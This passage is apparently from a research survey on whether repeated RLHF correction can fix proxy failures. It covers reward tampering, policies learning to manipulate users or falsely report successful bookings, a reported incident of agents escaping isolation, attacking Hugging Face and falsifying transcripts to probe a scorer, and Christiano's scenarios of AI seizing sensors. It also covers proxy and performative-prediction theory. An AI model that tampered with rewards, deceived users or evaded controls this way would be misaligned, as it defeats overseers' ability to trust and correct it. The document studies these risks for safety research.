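Suppose evaluators' scores for a policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 1,000 scores cuts the random error to 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. But if the policy's style leads every evaluator to add 0.3 points, the average is still 0.3 too high. With 100,000 scores, the random error falls to about 0.003 but the bias stays at 0.3, so the developers become more confident in a wrong figure.

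A refresh replaces old judgments with judgments of current outputs, but in this case the current outputs distort the judgments. Suppose a new policy's answers are 0.2 points worse than the old policy's, but only the new policy has the flattering manner, which adds 0.3 points to its scores. The new policy will then seem 0.1 points better. With 1,000 scores for each policy, that difference is more than twice its standard error, so it looks like a real improvement. The refreshed reward model learns to favour the new manner, and the next round of training strengthens it. To discover the bias, developers need judgments that the policy has not influenced.

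### Reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. In simplified form, the diagrams contain three kinds of path:

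action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

action → what the reward function observes → reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by doing the task. But the agent could also get reward by changing the reward function, either by rewriting it directly or by influencing the human feedback that trains it. It could also deceive the scorer's sensors, for example by taping a picture over a camera.

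In the paper's main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The highest-scoring plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, that earns 2 points per step, whereas accepting the correction and delivering only the diamond earns 1. An agent that maximizes reward therefore does better without the correction, even though it is available and accurate.

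A missing path in the diagram proves that there is no incentive, but a path shows only that one may exist. The analysis also concerns agents that learn while acting in the world. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so affecting the next reward model does not increase the policy's reward in that round. Answers can still become more persuasive over successive rounds, because evaluators prefer persuasive answers, the next reward model learns to score them highly, and the next round of training makes them more common.

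### Changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change people's preferences or change which people they serve. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. A news recommender that predicts clicks can do better by learning what its readers like. It can also do better if its readers become more predictable, either because their interests narrow or the unpredictable ones leave.

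Such shifts can be good. An effective collision warning system makes collisions rarer, which changes the data it receives. The theory of performative prediction describes what happens when a model is repeatedly refitted to such shifts. Krueger and colleagues ask whether a learner will acquire an incentive to cause them.

An incentive is called hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Training for immediate results should hide any incentive to change users, because the benefit comes later. In a test of this idea, learners played repeated rounds of a game in which cooperating loses the learner half a point immediately but earns it a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the present round should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced that result.

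The result changed with population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the reward was the same. Selection had favoured learners whose earlier choices were now increasing their rewards.

Developers do something similar when they run several versions of a chatbot for months and keep the one with the best ratings. That version may have won because it changed its users, even if no single training step rewarded it for doing so.

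Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its subject, and readers used the service more when the articles suited them and less when they didn't. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. New clicks would then make the recommender look excellent, because the readers it had served badly no longer supplied data. The researchers built both kinds of shift into the simulation, so the results show that selection can strengthen these shifts, but not that they are large in real services.

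### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a correction loop on this kind of feedback. In each round they collected conversations with the latest policy, recorded which ones users rated especially well or badly, and retrained the policy on those ratings. The policy was a small model that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the same model to simulate the users' ratings, except in one setting, where they used GPT-4o-mini.

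Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and each further round made it more extreme, even though each round supplied fresh judgments of the policy's current outputs. When users described an urge to steal or take drugs and rated agreement highly, the policy learned to encourage them. In another setting, the policy had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

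Not all real people would reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the counselling experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rated harmful encouragement highly, the policy learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's.

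The countermeasures had mixed effects. Adding standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful counselling but improved the policy's results on the public tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about the result and started discouraging users from travelling, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to reject. In two other settings, the policy learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

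The results depend on how the researchers simulated users and do not show how many real people would reward harmful answers. The researchers did find similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Later work has used real people, though it tests different parts of the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would give a chatbot's answer a "Love Reaction". Across ten past chatbot updates, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. The paper still recommends separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the signal mainly captures a positive tone. The high correlation means the reward model predicts users' reactions well, but it could be just as high if users were reacting to flattery.

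*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes research by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least in the short term, when users asked for everyday advice. This is evidence that agents can influence people this way, but not that training on people's ratings would lead agents to do so.

Feedback may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed openly documented models through every saved stage of training and concluded that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, before preference training begins. But the evidence conflicts. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an earlier finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not hold for OpenAI's, and other research found that preference datasets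 reward excessive protection of the user's self-image. Further feedback from people who like a habit will not remove it, even if the habit began in pretraining.

### How persuasive are current systems?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues, and were paid more for doing well. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

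In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. An evaluator who rates answers by how informative they seem could easily reward false ones.

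Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that a single conversation has little lasting effect on preferences, though many people talk to chatbots every day. Ratings are more of a concern, because developers usually collect them immediately after an answer, when persuasion is strongest.

These systems had instructions to change people's minds about politics or charity, not to defend their own work to an evaluator. The experiments did not test whether RLHF would lead models to try to persuade their evaluators, but they do suggest that a policy with an incentive to do so would now have the ability.

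### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents tried to influence a scorer by escaping the controls that should have kept them off the internet and breaking into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several models at the time, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the models had reduced safeguards.

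In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that an error had made impossible, and they were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

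The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications. Some agents also ran experiments because the results would help others, even though the experiments were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

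The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can treat a scorer and its records as things to study and alter. It also matters for correction, because developers use transcripts to find exploits, and a falsified transcript could hide the case they need to train on. But it is little evidence about human feedback. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned the automated scorer, not people. The agents were not trying to win an evaluator's approval or change anyone's preferences. The impossible tasks and reduced safeguards also make the incident a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

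### Protecting the feedback

Developers can try to train systems so that influencing the evaluators earns no reward. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from changing that function to give higher rewards later. But such an agent may have a reason to preserve its current reward function. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which defeats continual correction. Another version plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later choices, so it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the reward settings, and it ends up collecting diamonds. However, this version won't protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for likely corrections, and developers still have to supply a correct reward function.

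Another design uses the reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating them, but this can take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy.

Rewarding only immediate results is simpler, but it gives up useful long-term behaviour, such as a tutor setting hard exercises that help the student later. Selection among versions can also bring the incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to another. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation. A short horizon also doesn't prevent persuasion within one conversation. The harmful counselling that Williams and colleagues observed involved a single reply.

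Evaluators are harder to target when the system never interacts with them. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge an answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection weakens when annotators converse with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Developers can also measure the bias in users' ratings by comparing them with outside evaluators' ratings. With 1,000 scores from each group, a bias of 0.3 is nearly seven times the standard error of the difference. But if a persuasive answer misleads both groups equally, the difference is zero.

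Outside evaluators cost money, and they know less than users about what the user needed or what happened afterwards. They can also lose their independence. Chan (2025) warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that models may overfit to evaluations that developers repeat continually, and that current methods are too expensive to run that often. Developers would have to keep recruiting new evaluators and changing the tests.

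Isolated scoring keeps the scorer, its code and its records on systems that the agent cannot reach. It does not address persuasion or changes in the users, and OpenAI's agents got past the company's isolation. Stronger isolation takes engineering time and restricts the work an agent can do, since many useful tasks need outside access. A scorer can also consider an agent's whole history of actions, so an agent that covers a camera loses its reward even if the picture looks good. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable scorer exists whenever some fixed course of action reliably completes the task. But the scorer in their argument rewards only that course of action, and developers who knew what it was could program it directly.

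Finally, evaluators can judge a proposal before it takes effect. Everitt and colleagues mention a related method, decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical actions. For the failed booking, an evaluator would choose between "report the error" and "say that it succeeded" before any customer saw a reply. The action then cannot change the mood, preferences or records that its own rating depends on. But the evaluator has to predict the consequences instead of observing them. The policy also writes the proposal, and its wording may itself be persuasive.

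Judging every proposal would also be slow. At one minute each, a million proposals a day would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Developers could require approval only for actions that might do serious harm, but someone would have to decide which actions those are, and a policy that helped decide could influence that judgment too.

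## Does correction improve only what can be measured?

Even honest and careful evaluators may judge only part of what people want. A company might ask them to rate whether a tutoring chatbot's explanations are clear and correct, then remove every exploit that raises those ratings without improving the explanations. If nobody records whether pupils learn to solve problems on their own, these repairs do nothing to protect that skill. The proxy could become very accurate for clarity and correctness while the chatbot gets worse at teaching.

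### Two stories in which the repairs work

Christiano, who made the low-stakes argument for retraining, also described how continual correction could fail. Part I of his *What failure looks like* (2019) compares goals that are easy to measure with similar goals that are hard to measure. It is easier to measure whether an adviser has persuaded someone than whether the adviser has helped them find the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than to know how many crimes the police prevented. Trial and error works well when a goal is easy to measure, but otherwise people have to understand why an action would help. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects the gap between how well people achieve the two kinds of goals to widen.

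In his account, companies start to raise profits by manipulating consumers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People recognise these problems and respond sensibly by improving the proxies and restricting the abuses, which works "for a while". Then society becomes too complex for them to work out the repairs by reasoning alone, so they use trial and error for that too, which needs its own easily measured objective. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for some time.

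Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the repairs in more detail. In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defences that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. An automated adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages from it still look good.

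People fix all three problems. They penalize advisers for any fraud discovered later, train on the corrected audit figures, and check the city by satellite. They also install more cameras and audit the auditors. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that might ever lead to a report of trouble.

Eventually AI systems build and maintain the monitoring too, and people can't follow how it works. People train other systems to warn them of danger but can't tell real warnings from invented ones. Machines then seize the sensors and the stored data, and the reports remain favorable. By then people have no way to build better sensors, because any system they ask for help can only optimize something they already measure. Real improvements came from people thinking of new ways for things to go wrong, which they did too slowly.

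Christiano wrote that in the story alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects. In the discussion of the 2019 post, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories are still a demanding test for continual correction, because people notice and repair the early faults. Correction fails later, when nobody can tell what the proxy has left out.

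### Why effort moves to the rewarded task

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a similar problem in employment, where an employer can measure only some parts of a worker's job. Paying for results on a measured task makes time spent on it more valuable to the worker, who then spends less time on the other tasks.

Suppose a school cares equally about exam results and curiosity, and a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on each. A bonus for exam results gives the teacher a reason to move hours from curiosity to exam practice, and a larger bonus leads the teacher to move more. This happens even if the exam tests pupils' knowledge very well, so a more accurate exam wouldn't bring the hours back. Holmstrom and Milgrom can use this effect to explain why an employer may pay a fixed wage despite having good measures of output and workers who respond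 strongly to incentives.

The effect depends on the tasks competing for the same hours. If curious pupils also did better in exams, the bonus could improve both.

In RLHF, the nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is to optimize the reward less, with a strong KL penalty or early stopping. Continual correction is more ambitious because developers try to add the neglected task to the reward.

### Three goods and ten units

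A small example shows how much this can help. Suppose people value three goods, and total value is the sum of the square roots of their amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Each good starts at 2 units, which together use 6 units of resources. An optimizer can use a total of 10 units of resources and move them freely between the goods.

| Goods in the proxy | First | Second | Third | Total value |
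|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.24 |
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| First and second | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.47 |
| All three | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.48 |

Complete optimization leaves people worse off than at the start if the proxy includes only the first good. Adding the second good turns this loss into a small gain, but the third good still falls to zero. Developers who measured only the first two goods would see their combined value rise by 58 per cent, from 2.83 to 4.47, while the total value rose by 5 per cent.

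Whether the repaired proxy beats the starting point depends on how much the missing good matters. If the third good counted 1.5 times as much as each of the others, the starting point would be worth 4.95, and optimizing the first two would reduce the value to 4.47.

The harm also takes time to appear. Suppose the optimizer pursues only the first good but uses the four spare units before taking any from the other two. The total value rises to 5.28 when the amounts are 6, 2 and 2. It then declines as the optimizer takes equally from the second and third goods, but stays above the starting value until the first good reaches about 9.3 units. Even a very incomplete proxy can therefore be useful for most of the optimization, which gives developers time to correct it.

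### When an incomplete proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a proxy omits some of the attributes people value and optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute further to raise one that the proxy includes.

This does not have to be a disaster, so they look for conditions that make it one. Their condition, compactness, roughly requires that for any chosen level of value, however low, a big enough change in any direction would make the world either unaffordable or worse than that level, even if the attributes had no lower limits. If the condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the total value below the chosen level.

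They also give a simpler sufficient condition for compactness. It uses an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra value from a small increase divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows, and the cost of a further increase never becomes negligible.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower limits may prevent the harm. In one of Neth's examples, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, and an optimizer that pursues only happiness ends at a value of about 4.25. This leaves people worse off if they started with 3 units of each, but slightly better off if they started with 2.

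Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get. In the three-goods example, the total value can't fall below zero, but optimizing only the first good still does harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in the best feasible state. Complete optimization of the proxy then can't reach the best state, although it may still improve on the starting point. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Complete optimization then leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

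The three-goods example satisfies Minimal Balance whether the proxy includes one good or two. It doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, since 5, 5 and 0 is better than the starting point, yet the one-good proxy still does harm. So Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. A looser condition would cover this case by requiring only that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their minimum be worse than the starting point. With only the first good in the proxy, the best such state has a value of 3.16.

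These results describe the eventual outcome of optimization, but not how soon the harm begins. As Neth points out, they are compatible with a proxy that helps in the short run.

### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a case in which a person can inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the machine a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because the machine might destroy a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. They therefore assume that the machine is efficient and takes from omitted attributes only when this helps increase the proxy.

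The person can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Any gain on this proxy is a real gain as long as the state remains close enough to the current one, because the machine is moving resources to where they matter more. As the state changes, other attributes become more sensitive, and the person updates the proxy. The guarantee holds only if the machine moves slowly enough between updates to stay where the current proxy is reliable. This condition formalizes the concern about correction lag. The person must also remain able to change the proxy.

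A stronger result assumes that the machine keeps every attribute omitted from the proxy constant. If the proxy also always includes the most and least sensitive attributes, repeated updates approach the best possible state. The three-goods example shows how quickly this can happen.

| Proxy in use | Amounts afterwards | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| First good, until the spare units run out | 6, 2, 2 | 5.28 |
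| First and second, third held constant | 4, 4, 2 | 5.41 |
| First and third, second held constant | 3, 4, 3 | 5.46 |
| First and second, third held constant | 3.5, 3.5, 3 | 5.47 |

After three updates, the value is within 0.01 of the best possible, although no proxy included more than two goods.

Neth objects that this method assumes away the original problem. Every attribute may need to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know each attribute's sensitivity, which requires a measure of true value. Finally, they must keep the omitted attributes constant, even if they cannot observe them. People who could do all this would have little reason to use a proxy.

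The objection is strongest for attributes that nobody can measure at all. Others can be measured, but only with a lot of work. A school could interview a sample of pupils about their curiosity once a year, even if it couldn't do so after every lesson. It could then use the interviews to decide what to add to a quicker measure that it uses every week.

Neth accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure and suggests a less demanding version of correction. People optimize a proxy until things seem to be getting worse overall, then stop and look for a better one. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. In the three-goods example, someone who stopped optimizing the first good at the first sign of decline would keep a value of about 5.28. With the first two goods in the proxy, stopping when the spare units ran out would give 4, 4 and 2 units of the three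 goods, worth 5.41, without anyone measuring the third. In practice, though, the effects may be delayed, and people may not be able to tell whether the optimization or something else caused the decline.

### Would people notice?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post from the end of the 2010s, doubts that people would let measurable goals crowd out everything else. It gives the example of the mathematician George Dantzig, who used an optimization method he had invented to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the options, and the next solution called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he chose a common-sense diet. The post argues that people usually try a new method widely, find out where it fails and stop using it there, with little harm along the way.

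Dantzig noticed each fault at once, but his repairs never produced a diet that he wanted to eat. He was safe because he could read the menu before dinner and ignore it. One commenter similarly argued that people could reject the advice of early algorithms, whereas newer systems may act before anyone understands their mistakes. Another commenter thought that Christiano's story applied only once AI was running most of the economy, a situation with little historical precedent.

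The post also asks why ease of measurement should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets, and finds no particular evidence that the predicted drift had begun. The GPT-4o update of 2025, which relied partly on users' immediate ratings, is a clearer example of this drift. Users noticed the flattery within days, as the critic would expect, but a slow decline in something that a single conversation does not reveal, such as their ability to work without help, would be much harder to notice.

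In the discussion of Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman gave a different reason to think a long period of gradual drift was unlikely. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it at once to build better-aligned systems and undo harms such as manipulation by services that maximize clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, AI systems would soon take almost complete control. Christiano agreed that an open takeover might follow within about a year, but he thought the important failure would have happened earlier, while people could still change course.

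### When drift becomes irreversible

People may notice a problem and still fail to correct it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses what could make the situation permanent. Competition could discourage any one company or government from giving up a profitable system, and those who benefit could lobby against restrictions. People might also disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the official measures would all be improving. These pressures would delay a correction, but Clarke thinks two others could prevent it altogether. Society might become unable to function without the systems, and the systems might resist changes that would lower their scores.

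Dependence is a particular problem for continual correction, because many repairs require an alternative to switch to. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day because it still had a working copy. A country that had closed most of its medical schools because AI systems did the work of doctors could not replace those systems with human doctors so quickly.

Clarke looks for historical evidence that such changes can become permanent. In New Zealand, individual Māori tribes gained from selling land to the British for guns and tools, and a tribe without guns was in danger from its neighbours. But the sales also helped the British settle and gain power, which they later used to confiscate land and fight those who resisted. Each sale could look like an improvement at the time, while the Māori as a whole lost control of their future. Clarke considers such precedents far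 from decisive.

A measure can be partly right and still mislead. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' pay and promotion. Clarke reports that in one year New York's recorded crime rate was down by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. If the officers were right, the recorded fall was twice the real one, but crime still fell. Clarke still thinks it plausible that pressure to meet the targets made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been, because other successful policies began at the same time and officers under-recorded crimes and targeted people unjustly.

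The misreporting came to light partly because people could question the officers. Clarke worries that tampering by AI systems would be harder to discover. The researcher Rohin Shah replied that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers doesn't necessarily make an institution harder to understand. He accepted that replacing a whole institution with a single system probably would make it harder to understand.

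### Can AI make more things measurable?

Goals that were once unmeasurable can become measurable. Language models, for example, can now grade qualities that no simple statistic measures. In 2025 and 2026, Shao et al. and Ye and Benton used such grades to train models to write research answers, short stories and research plans, with good results.

Even a crude measure can prevent the worst neglect. In the three-goods example, suppose developers add the third good to the proxy but give it only half its correct weight. The optimizer then provides about 4.4 units of each of the first two goods and 1.1 of the third, for a total value of 5.27. This recovers about four fifths of the value lost by leaving the third good out.

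The result is very different if the optimizer can fake the new measure. If a convincing imitation of the third good takes slightly fewer resources to produce than the real thing, the optimizer will put about a third of its resources into the imitation, and the total value will fall to about 3.65. That is lower than both the starting point and the 4.47 that people would get if the proxy ignored the third good.

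In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, correction helped most with the formulaic style that many of the penalties targeted. Clinical accuracy did not fall, though it might have if the qualities had been competing for a fixed budget. A language model can sometimes improve in several ways at once, so the three-goods example may exaggerate the conflict. The original reward model may also have partly protected clinical accuracy.

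All of this work makes it easier to measure things that experts can already judge. The experiments did not involve qualities that experts cannot judge or effects that take years to appear. AI safety research may include many such qualities, as Bowkis and colleagues argue. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, which is much the same imbalance that Christiano predicted.

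AI systems might also help people notice what a proxy omits. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* says little about such help, though Christiano acknowledged that much would depend on how well people used AI for alignment work. Developers could test this by writing a rubric that omits a quality experts can judge, training a policy against that rubric, and repairing every exploit of the remaining criteria. They could then measure whether the omitted quality declined, and whether AI assistants that had not seen the full list of criteria identified it before the experts did.

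## When does repeated retraining settle down, and on what?

Each correction changes the policy, and the changed policy produces the data for the next correction. This loop may settle on a model that further retraining doesn't change, or each correction may cause a larger change than the last. Most of the mathematics comes from research on people who respond to decisions about them, such as applicants for loans or school places.

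### People who adapt to a rule

Children whose parents own many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to study how people change their features to suit a known rule. The school can't depend on keeping its rule secret, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions.

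"Strategic Classification" describes a game in which a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. A player called Contestant sees the rule and can change an applicant's features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes the features whenever a change costing less than 2 would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Jury wants each applicant to get the decision that their original features deserved.

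Jury can do this by anticipating the response. Suppose each extra book costs 0.02 and the school wants to admit families that started with at least 100 books. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, so the school should demand 199. A family that started with 100 will buy the 99 it needs, but a family that started with 99 would need 100 more and will not buy them. The decisions are correct, but many deserving families have to buy books they do not need.

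This solution requires Jury to know what changes cost. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for simple costs, such as the price of books, and prove that for costs in general, finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier at detecting spam reviews on a Brazilian social network, even when the assumed costs were inaccurate. Organisations that cannot predict how people will respond usually retrain on new data instead.

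### The convergence theorem

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what happens if people keep retraining a model whose predictions are performative. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be a model's parameters. Deploying the model produces data with distribution D(θ), where D is called the distribution map. Retraining finds the model G(θ) with the lowest average loss on those data. A performatively stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, so G(θ) = θ.

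Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance the data points would have to travel.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined minimum that does not shift much when the data change.
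- The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ / β

If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the average slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, so the two minimums are at most βεd/γ apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

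If any one of the three conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the prediction switches between 0 and 1, and this continues forever. The outcome jumps when the prediction crosses one half, so no finite ε bounds how fast the data change with the prediction.

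The condition can also be stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people altered their features a little, but didn't converge when they altered them a lot. Only the smallest sensitivity, 0.01, met the theorem's condition, but retraining also converged at some larger ones.

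### A stable model that is wrong

Suppose a travel website predicts the ratings of a group of hotels whose true quality averages 10. Higher predictions bring the hotels more money, and they spend some of it on fake reviews. This gaming adds a times the last prediction to the average rating. If the website retrains by minimizing squared error, then

next prediction = 10 + a × last prediction

For squared error, γ and β are equal and ε equals a, so the theorem guarantees convergence if a is below 1. The website's first model predicts 0.

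| Refit | Prediction when a = 0.5 | Prediction when a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | grows without limit |

When a is 0.5, the predictions settle at 20. The ratings then also average 20, so the model fits its data exactly and retraining no longer changes it. But half of each rating comes from gaming, so the model overstates true quality by 10.

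Stronger feedback makes the stable point worse and slows convergence to it. When a is 0.9, the predictions approach 100 and take 22 refits to get nine tenths of the way there, compared with four when a is 0.5. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, in practice people stop retraining once the changes fall below some threshold. If a website stopped once a refit changed the prediction by less than 1, it would stop at about 91, while the overstatement was still growing.

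Even runaway predictions can settle if the rating scale has a maximum. When a is 1.2 and no rating can exceed 100, the prediction reaches 100 at the seventh refit and stays there.

### Stable and optimal points

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that its own deployment produces. Finding one means comparing models on the data each would produce, whereas retraining takes the current data as given. The rule that requires 199 books is performatively optimal.

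Stable and optimal points can differ, as a version of Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin shows. Suppose a coin would land heads 70 per cent of the time if nobody forecast it, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which matches the chance of heads that it produces. The optimal forecast is about 83 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only about 77 per cent of the time. It has a slightly lower average squared error than the stable forecast, 0.183 against 0.188, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

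Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart the two points can be:

distance between stable and optimal ≤ 2Lε / γ

Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as the data change. If L and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.1, the two points are at most 0.2 apart. The limit is larger when feedback is stronger. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest loss of any available model.

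Neither the stable point nor the optimal point has to match the target. In the hotel example, both predictions are 20, which is 10 too high. They are both 20 because that prediction fits the ratings exactly. If the loss measured error against true quality, the optimal prediction would be 10, but the website would need to know true quality to calculate that loss.

### Slow responses and infrequent retraining

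The hotels might take time to respond, which would slow the change in predictions but not alter the eventual outcome. If their gaming moves only halfway to its new level each round, the predictions with a = 0.5 go 10, 12.5, 14.4 and still settle at 20. With a = 1.2 they go 10, 16, 22.6 and still grow without limit.

Delay helps more when people's response pushes the outcome away from the prediction, as when drivers crowd onto a road that an app expects to be clear. If a is −1.2 and the response is immediate, the predictions swing more and more widely: 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9. If the response covers only half the remaining distance each round, they go 10, 4, 4.6 and settle near 4.5.

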